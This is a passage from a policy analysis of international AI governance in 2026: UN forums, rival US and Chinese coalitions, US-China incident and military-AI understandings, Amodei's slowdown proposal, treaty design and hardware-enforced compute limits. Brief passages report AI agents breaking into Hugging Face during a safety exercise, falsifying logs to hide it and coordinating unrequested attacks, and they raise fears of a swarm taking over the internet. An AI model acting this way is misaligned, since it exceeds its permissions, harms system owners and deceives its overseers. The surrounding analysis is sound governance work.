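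These states want access to compute and models, and a share in the decisions. According to a UN statement in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in its rules. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

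That ranking makes sense for a government whose citizens cannot yet use the technology. About 2.2 billion people are still offline. A rule requiring costly tests before training large models would barely affect the companies that already train them, but it could keep new ones out. States that had no say in the rule could end up buying AI from the same few suppliers for decades. Many countries without nuclear weapons made a similar objection when rich countries that already enriched uranium asked them not to start enriching it.

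Leading states have reason to be careful about what they share, because models have both civilian and military uses and a rival can end up using chips sent to a friendly country, as happened in South-East Asia.

The two concerns conflict most sharply over who controls access, because no arrangement gives the buyer full independence and the supplier full control. A supplier that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, but its foreign users stay dependent. If they download the model instead, the supplier can't take it back. But much of what poorer states ask for doesn't raise this conflict. Training civil servants or connecting villages to the internet doesn't spread dangerous capability, and rich states could pay for it without any new rule on AI.

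The UN has given these states a place to speak. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that representatives of 170 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for guaranteed access for developing countries. He also conceded that the Dialogue was "about civilian AI, but AI does not respect that line", since armies were already using the same models and chips.

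The scientific panel is more independent but has no power. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). They declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise their evidence. A government can therefore accept the panel's whole report without changing what it does.

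At a UN summit the same week, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could get more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A proposed UN fund for AI might have been a more concrete answer, but she said in July that it was too early to discuss figures.

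### Rival offers from Beijing and Washington

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement to create it. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement commits the organization to "extensive consultation" and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Those aims would not require any member, including China, to limit a model or open a data centre to inspectors.

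China presents itself as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive American club. Just Security notes that Beijing developed this image in direct opposition to American export controls. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy specialists, some of whom dismissed the new organisation as mostly optics, with few African participants. That is slightly unfair, since Stan, citing Reuters, counts ten African countries among the founders, more than a third of the total. The specialists' view that China has helped other countries more through open models than through diplomacy is better supported.

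The United States offers countries a place in a supply chain through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. The initiative brings countries together under a non-binding declaration to secure chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Washington plans three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Several specialists doubted that this was enough to match the initiative's ambitions.

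In Paris, Vance warned governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. His warning about dependence also applies to American suppliers. Since Washington got Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June 2026, many Pax Silica members have asked for reassurance about their access to American models. Running a Chinese model on its own machines would solve only part of the problem for a country, because it would still rely on Chinese companies to keep releasing new versions.

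Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. Joining both makes sense for a country with no frontier lab, since neither membership binds it to much and each may bring chips, models or money. It also gives both great powers a reason to keep their demands low, because if one made safety rules a condition of its help, the other could win the country over by asking for nothing.

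### Must a broad agreement be shallow?

Agreements with more participants seem to require less of them. Only the Convention, which has 21 signatories, places binding duties on how states use AI. The New Delhi declaration has more than four times as many endorsers but requires nothing of them, and the UN Dialogue, which is open to everyone, is a forum for discussion.

The Paris and New Delhi summits are the closest thing to a fair test of whether weaker text wins signatures, because they were part of the same series and a year apart. The New Delhi text was weaker, and the two most prominent holdouts from Paris signed it. This fits the claim, but other things changed too. India may have been better than France at recruiting Asian and African governments, and the Trump administration was only three weeks old at the time of the Paris summit.

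Smaller groups have not reliably agreed to stronger commitments, either. The 11 signatories in Seoul produced a non-binding statement, and so far the 29 founders in Shanghai have announced only general aims. The EU's AI Act does impose binding duties, because the EU has courts and can make law for its members. But even these 27 states, most of them military allies, excluded military AI from the Act.

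The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that an agreement can have both inspectors and nearly universal membership. States could accept it because the weapons had limited military value. How strict an agreement is therefore seems to depend less on how many states join than on how much each would lose to a rival by complying. AI agreements among many states tend to be weaker partly because a larger group is more likely to include a state that would lose a lot.

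The example of child safety supports this explanation. A country that makes chatbots safer for children gives its rivals no military advantage, so it can act without waiting for them. Baerbock urged governments to do that, and in June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, called for AI systems suited to the user's age. A country that stopped training models useful for cyberattack would have more reason to worry about whether its rivals had stopped too.

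A shallow agreement can deepen later. The Council of Europe's treaty is a framework that further instruments may supplement, and a protocol could add duties on particular systems. A protocol could not easily add military duties, because the organisation's statute would still be an obstacle. The specialists whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN General Assembly would produce anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

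## What have the United States and China agreed between themselves?

American and Chinese presidents have made each other a few short promises about AI since November 2024. None of them limits what either country may build.

### From nuclear launch to an incident channel

The first promise, made by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, was that humans must stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Thirteen months later, neither government voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that demanded much the same thing. Perhaps they did not want other states to have a say in how they run their arsenals.

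Little more happened until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a danger both governments face. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports at separate meetings to create a better atmosphere.

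On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same commitments but calls the technology AI, while the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI.

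Trump did not want to go much further. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

The two governments have not publicly explained how the channel will work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would probably prompt an alert. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Triolo thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on how serious an incident has to be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution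 expects the two sides to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The two countries need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it, because once a channel exists, each will also draw conclusions from the other's silence. Suppose China finds that an American AI agent has broken into a hospital's network, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the United States would send an alert after 90% of accidents but after only 20% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. If an alert arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 9%. If no alert arrives, it rises to about 77%. The United States would then look like an attacker even if it had stayed silent only because it thought the incident too small to report.

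### What came of the November meeting?

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He was describing a plan, since he spoke nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for that month, while The Korea Times wrote that the "next exchange" probably meant the presidents' meeting. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account includes a promise of more cooperation on it, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But VOA's *US, China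 leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published the following week, does not mention a meeting of officials, an exchange of testing methods or a working alert channel.

In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA. The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen promises talks on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Full text*). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

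Bessent's own wording leaves it unclear which military decisions a rule would cover. In the same interview, he said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A rule covering "any" military decision would stop an army from letting a drone choose its own target, but one covering only major actions would allow this if the strike was small enough. If the rule applied only to launching an operation, a general could order an attack and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

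Even the strictest version would not guarantee that the person involved used much judgement. People took part in the strike on the school in Minab. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

### Why were these promises easier to make than limits?

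A leader who let software decide when to launch nuclear weapons would endanger their own country. Each government therefore has good reason to keep the 2024 promise even if the other breaks it, and neither needs inspectors to feel reasonably safe.

The Shenzhen understanding is different, because an army that took people out of its decisions might act faster in a war. Its rival would struggle to detect the change, which would be in software and orders. The understanding was easy to accept mainly because it is vague. The Pentagon can go ahead with its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and China can continue its work on drone swarms, as long as a person takes some part in whatever each government regards as a major action.

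A government that sends an alert gives up some secrecy, because the alert reveals that a company lost control of a system and may reveal how. American companies run more of the most capable models, so the United States might have more to report. But each government would decide what to send, and the victim of a serious break-in would often discover it anyway. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

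| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Gain from breaking it secretly | Published means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Almost none | Very small, at great risk to the state that does it | None |
| Alerts about AI incidents, September 2026 | Some secrecy and embarrassment | Avoids both, unless the victim finds out | None |
| Humans involved in major military actions, November 2026 | Small while "major" is undefined | Possibly faster decisions in war | None |
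| A ceiling on training compute, not agreed | High for American labs, and for China if it fixes the gap | Possibly the lead in AI | Would need inspection of chips and data centres |

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said that the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. He argued that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought that talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

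Keeping chips out of the AI talks also helped both sides agree. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the presidents met anyway. But neither side could then trade chips for limits on AI development, as Britain and the United States once traded their Pacific bases for a smaller Japanese fleet.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

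Less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something much closer to a limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on attacks nobody asked for, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

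Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models rather than pause, but would take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan starts with the companies, which would give evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

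Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that slowing down AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", but that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world (quoted in ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that he wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The day after the essay appeared, he told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

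Amodei had not changed his mind by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomed the incident channel and said the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also outlined an American law with speed limits to prevent AI from taking over all the work of improving itself.

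### "Cold War playbook" and "whoever wins AI, wins"

China's foreign ministry answered the first essay two days after it appeared. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. In the remarks Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

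Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was more direct, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI in an editorial. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU. de usar un "manual de Guerra Fría" contra su IA* (2026), the alleged plan is to choke China's development first, so that the gap widens, and then negotiate a slowdown. The editorial also accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Another Global Times article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed his position to worries about competition.

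Trump disliked the plan because he feared that slowing down would let China catch up, whereas Beijing complained that the plan would keep China behind. Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger.

Both fears can be reasonable, because the effect of an American slowdown depends on what happens to China's pace. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, the average gap on Epoch AI's index, and both countries normally advance at the same pace. The slowdown figures below are invented.

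| American pace | Chinese pace | American lead after a year, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 7 |
| Half | Full | 1 |
| Half | Three-quarters, because of chip controls | 4 |
| Half | Half, under a common speed limit | 7 |
| Half | Three-eighths, if each country halves the pace it could otherwise manage | 8.5 |

If American companies slow down alone, they lose almost their whole lead over China in a year, which is what Trump fears. Chip controls would preserve more than half of it. Amodei thinks the controls would let American companies be careful without losing too much of their lead, but Beijing sees them as the United States setting the pace for both countries.

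Two versions of the rule would treat the two countries equally on paper. If both accepted a limit of half the normal pace, the controls in this example would not slow China any further, because it could still reach that pace without the forbidden chips. The controls would matter only if China broke the agreement or the agreement ended. But if each country had to halve the pace it could otherwise manage, both the controls and the agreement would slow China, and it would fall further behind.

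### Does the text support either reading?

Global Times is right that Amodei wants to keep China behind. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic had already argued in its policy paper on 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The November essay also proposes keeping the export controls during any cooperation with China, so China could not expect to end them by cooperating.

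The text supports the newspaper's other charges less well. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China, so it is hard to say he would exclude it from AI governance. He also writes that his steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", so he does not insist on finishing the steps on China's chips before talks begin. Much of his plan would also restrict American companies, and someone who only wanted to contain China would have no reason to put evaluators inside Anthropic or limit how fast it can improve its models.

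The charge of commercial motives is harder to judge. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, and its chief executive promises that companies need not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. But a company that slowed down before its rivals would risk losing customers, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who both compete with Anthropic, said they agreed with the call to slow down.

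The essay can also be read as a proposal about safety, since both its reasons for slowing down concern AI that escapes human control, whichever country builds it. But Amodei also considers a Chinese lead dangerous, so he sees the chip controls as a safety measure too. A Chinese official who considered an American lead dangerous could use the same reasoning to demand that China catch up before anyone slowed down.

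During the 2025 trade war, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. In September 2026 the White House was still asking for shipments to return to "appropriate levels". If a Chinese company had proposed that both countries slow AI development while Beijing kept restricting rare earths to protect a Chinese lead, few people in Washington would have considered it a safety plan.

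Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to compute. Amodei cannot answer it, because he runs a company and does not speak for the American government. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But Trump would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition could rule out a slowdown of American labs before China had to say whether it would join.

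## Can terms be written that leave neither side worse placed?

Amodei's plan gives Beijing little reason to join. Drafters of earlier treaties also had to win over reluctant rivals. They varied how much each side gave up and what it got in return, and set when duties would start and how a member could leave.

### Unequal cuts, equal result

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both sides ended with none, but the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. The Federation of American Scientists reports that inspectors watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. The Soviet Union also gave up 825 launchers and the United States 289, according to International Information Programs, a US government office.

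A limit of zero left little to argue about when counting missiles, and it made cheating easier to prove, since a single banned missile was a violation. The bargain was also less lopsided than it looks from the totals. Soviet SS-20s threatened Europe and Asia but could not reach most of the United States, while American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit the Soviet Union within minutes. NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy new missiles while pressing for talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. By 1987 Moscow could get rid of those missiles by giving up its own.

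In AI, the leader would have to make the larger cut. If a common ceiling of 50 units of compute brought the leader down from 100 and left the follower at 15, the leader would ask what threat it had removed in return. A ban on one narrow class of model, such as models built to attack power grids, would be closer to the INF Treaty. The follower would object that the leader's engineers still knew how to build them. Soviet and American engineers kept their knowledge too, but restarting a missile factory takes much longer than copying a model from a hidden drive.

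Terms that treat two states equally can also leave both at a disadvantage to states outside the agreement. From the mid-2000s, Russia complained that the INF Treaty denied it weapons that neighbours such as China were building. When Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would leave, he cited China's missiles as well as Russian cheating. An AI cap agreed between the United States and China would have to provide for a third state catching up.

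### Chips for inspections

A state can also offer a concession on one subject in return for a concession on another, as Britain and the United States did with their Pacific bases. The obvious trade in AI is for the United States to relax its chip controls and for China to open its data centres to inspectors. Each side would worry that the other might back out after getting what it wanted. China could expel the inspectors at any time and keep the chips already delivered, and the next American president could stop the shipments after inspectors had already seen inside the data centres.

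Delivering the compute in instalments would reduce both risks. The leader might sell the follower 3 units at the end of each year of full inspections, for five years. A follower that started with 15 units would finish with 30, but if it expelled the inspectors after the first delivery, it would have gained only 3. The arrangement is weakest after the last delivery, when the follower has no more chips to expect. Continuing to sell it newer chips would help, because old ones soon become outdated. Karl Mueller writes in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour.

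The United States could still object that a follower with more chips could catch up faster if it broke the deal. But the United States would learn where China's chips are, which it does not know now and Beijing may not know either. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could ruin an agreement that both governments wanted, because China could not account for all its chips and the United States would assume it was hiding them. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. An amnesty for Chinese companies that declared smuggled chips might be an easy first item to trade.

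### More time and money for poorer members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. China and India still stayed out. In 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which made it harder for those countries to buy and sell them. Finke notes that no state has withdrawn.

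China counted as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, and its extra years of making refrigerants posed no military threat to the United States. If a compute cap took effect for China even seven months later than for the United States, the United States could lose its whole lead. Longer deadlines therefore suit states with no frontier lab much better than a rival. A fund could help those states pay for testing, secure data centres and access to models. The United States and China would each suspect the other of using the fund to win allies, as they already do with Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation, so both would have to pay into it and share control.

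The ozone negotiators also worked in two stages. A convention in 1985 committed states mainly to research, and binding limits followed two years later. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast to follow that order. He would start with the limits and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later.

### A treaty that waits for the rival

A treaty that takes effect only after named states have joined can remove a state's fear of being the only one bound. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others, and it took effect within two years. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs 44 named states. Eight of them have never ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification, so the treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

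For AI, the list of states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect would have to be short, perhaps just the United States and China. Even then, either could block the treaty by doing nothing, and a leader that was pulling ahead would gain from every month of delay. The follower could ask for a temporary freeze during ratification, but the leader would then have to hold back before it knew whether the treaty would ever bind its rival.

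A treaty can also loosen its limits if a rival stays out. In 1936, after Japan had walked out of naval talks, Britain, the United States and France agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, rising to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States fitted 16-inch guns to its next battleships. But Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns to avoid delaying its ships, and its King George V class went to war with them. An AI treaty could likewise raise its cap if an outsider passed a certain level, but this would protect only members that could use the higher cap in time.

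### Agreeing how the limits end

Finke surveyed the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of the treaties specifies what would have to happen for its members to declare success and end it. Most give only an expiry date or a way for members to withdraw. A cap on AI needs more than that, because its supporters mostly want to lift it once AI is safe enough, and rivals will disagree about when that is.

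Each way of deciding when to raise the cap has a flaw. With a fixed date, companies could spend the last year preparing for a race. If the cap rose only after a period without serious AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep it could cause one. A few years without such accidents from today's models also would not prove that stronger ones were safe. A council of experts could judge the research itself, but Washington might care most about AI escaping control and Beijing most about unemployment.

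Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. Requiring agreement protects each government from being outvoted, but a leader who expected to win a race could reject every proposal and wait for the cap to expire. If the cap instead stayed until both sides agreed to raise it, the side it suited could veto any increase. Raising the cap by a set amount each year would remove both vetoes, but the cap would then rise whether or not anyone had made AI safer.

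Withdrawal clauses raise a similar problem. Finke proposes a four-month exit clause for extraordinary circumstances only. It is mainly a protection against capable outsiders, and he would drop it if they all joined. Any member of the Washington naval treaty could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, so no navy had to keep to limits that a rival had left. Two years would be far too long for an AI leader with a seven-month advantage.

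### Shared benefits, and bans on what neither side wants

The NPT offered its members peaceful nuclear technology, and several AI proposals offer access to models or a share of the wealth they create. This is a good offer to a state with no lab of its own, but less attractive to China, which would not want its economy to depend on models that an American company could switch off. The United States would object to handing over the models themselves, since a rival could study and copy them. The two countries could more easily share what AI produces, such as a vaccine or a fix for widely used software, because that would not change which of them had the better model.

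An agreement could also start with uses that neither government wants. Both fear a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, and neither would gain much from a model that copies itself onto other people's computers. The superpowers similarly cooperated on the NPT because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Neither side would need much compensation for accepting such rules, because each would mostly follow them anyway. But the rules would not limit the race between the two, and their details could hide a disadvantage to one side. If Washington insisted on banning open models to stop terrorists, China would lose more. Beijing could respond by proposing a rule that required safety tests before any model's release, open or closed.

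### Who would lead, inspect and punish?

Several proposals combine these terms into a complete system. They differ most in how they would affect the lead and what would happen after a breach.

| Proposal | Who keeps the lead | Who inspects | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | The current leader | An agency that checks national regulators and, later, data centres | Members decide on penalties |
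| Chip treaty modelled on the NPT | The states that control the supply of chips | The same agency | Exporters stop selling chips to the violator |
| US-led allied project | The United States and its allies | The partners, with agreements with rivals left until last | No agreed penalty for rivals outside it |
| Limits built into chips | Whichever side the agreed settings favour | International staff at chip factories, helped by national spies | Chips shut down if they detect tampering, and states retaliate if they don't |
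| Plan A | The United States in compute, by a smaller margin, and nobody in training methods | Each country, plus the public through published records | Each country can destroy the other's new data centres |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes versions of the first three. An International AI Agency would check that each country regulated its largest training runs and would spread the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants and promotes nuclear power. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow advanced chips to go only to states whose regulation the agency had certified. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear supplies. Each item that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to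 three companies.

This could appeal to China more than the present controls do, since it would offer chips in exchange for regulation and inspection. But the penalty would be much harder on China than on the United States. American companies design most of the best chips, and the other countries that could cut off the United States if it broke the rules, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, are its partners. The threat against China would also weaken as Chinese factories improved. A fairer version would need suppliers on both sides or a stock of chips held in a neutral country, and neither exists.

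Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrow from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both large training runs and dangerous research. They admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information, but they prefer it to a race, which they consider more dangerous. That argument can persuade a leading state if it fears losing control of AI, but not if it fears only China.

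The allied project would treat rivals least equally. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together, which he thinks could be safer and more legitimate than leaving it to companies or one government. China would be left out until the last stage. Mueller suggests that even a group without China might reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing believed that America's allies would restrain Washington. Beijing might be less reassured by a group that included Japan.

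### Is arms control the wrong tool?

The papers in Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned the papers with RAND. Vaynman and Volpe, who give the fullest argument, place AI in their "dead zone", where inspectors would see too many military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty.

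They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies instead. Its members would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by putting hidden digital marks in military systems or running them on separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. States outside the cartel would have to follow the same standards to buy military AI from its members.

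Marking military models would require little of the leader, which could keep all its models and would have to reveal only which ones were military. But a state that wanted to hide a weapon could leave it unmarked, and inspectors looking for unmarked weapons would need the same access that Vaynman and Volpe consider too dangerous. The cartel would also set stricter rules for non-members than for members, reviving the NPT's division of states into two classes. It seems more useful as preparation for later limits than as a substitute for them.

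In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI will probably not let a state destroy all of a careful rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or give it a perfect defence against them. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could fall behind in AI without risking conquest, and would have less to fear from unequal terms. This applies to the United States and China, but not to Taiwan or Ukraine. Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a president who thought a rival was about to neutralise the country's nuclear weapons might attack even if the engineers knew the rival could not do so.

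### Rules built into the chips

In *Part III*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips that could enforce an agreement themselves. Each chip would contain an extra "guarantee processor" that could prove what the chip had done and, in some versions, block work that broke the rules. Governments could update the rules later, with safeguards such as requiring approval from both sides.

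A government that has only promised in writing to stop can start a forbidden training run the day it changes its mind. If its chips block such runs, it must first defeat the protection on thousands of them or secretly make others, which takes longer and gives its rival more chances to notice. A state that knows its rival cannot start quickly also has less reason to start first. Aarne and Petrie conclude from a simple model that agreements enforced this way could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though the model allows only all-or-nothing choices and outcomes.

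The chips would not have to be perfect to deter cheating. In Gan's game, cheating stops being worthwhile once it fails at least 32% of the time. Inspectors who caught 20% of secret programmes in time would not be enough on their own. If the chips also defeated 20% of attempts to tamper with them, and the rival learned of each failure, cheating would succeed only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). That would be enough to make cheating not worthwhile in the game, though a cautious government might still dislike those odds.

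The harder problem is getting rivals to trust the same chip. China would have some reason to fear hidden backdoors in American chips, because people have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One solution is to give each chip two guarantee processors, one from each side, and to lock the chip if they disagree. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the protection from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Using two processors would stop either side from secretly allowing itself forbidden work, but a hidden fault in one side's processor could also shut down the other side's data centres in a crisis.

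Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one finished device in every 1,000 for thorough testing. If a state slipped in 1,000 altered devices, testers would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one. This sampling is useful against a secret training run, which needs many chips. But stealing a powerful model might take just one altered device, and testers would have only a 0.1% chance of picking it.

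Most chips that companies have already bought have no such processor, which is another weakness. States would have to register these chips, limit them or wait for them to become obsolete. The leader owns more of them, so the follower would want the terms to cover them from the start, while the leader would prefer to begin with new chips.

### Plan A: slow down together, then stop at human level

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines more of these terms in one deal than any other proposal. The group, led by Kokotajlo, calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan would have the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown".

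The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. They could find about 98.5% of the existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the project. The chips would go to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. From the early 2030s, both would raise a common limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. Around 2035 they would pause at AI as good as the best human experts, and use that AI until about 2040 to work out how to make stronger AI safe. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level.

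Under Plan A, companies would publish how they train their models, so the United States would lose its advantage in methods. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China and part of the reason China might accept the plan. In return, the United States would keep more compute. Kokotajlo would be happy for negotiators to change the exact terms.

The American advantage in compute would still shrink a great deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the plan's figures, in which the US share of the world's AI compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. The United States would go from having ten times as much compute as China to having less than twice as much. If the deal collapsed at that point, China would be in a far better position to win a race than it is today.

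The plan would let each side destroy what the other has built since the deal. The United States might put its new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without bombing its home territory. The new chips would also need regular codes from the rival to keep working. Each country would store, out of its rival's reach, about as much compute as it had before the deal. If both sides destroyed or disabled the other's new chips, the United States would again have about ten times China's compute.

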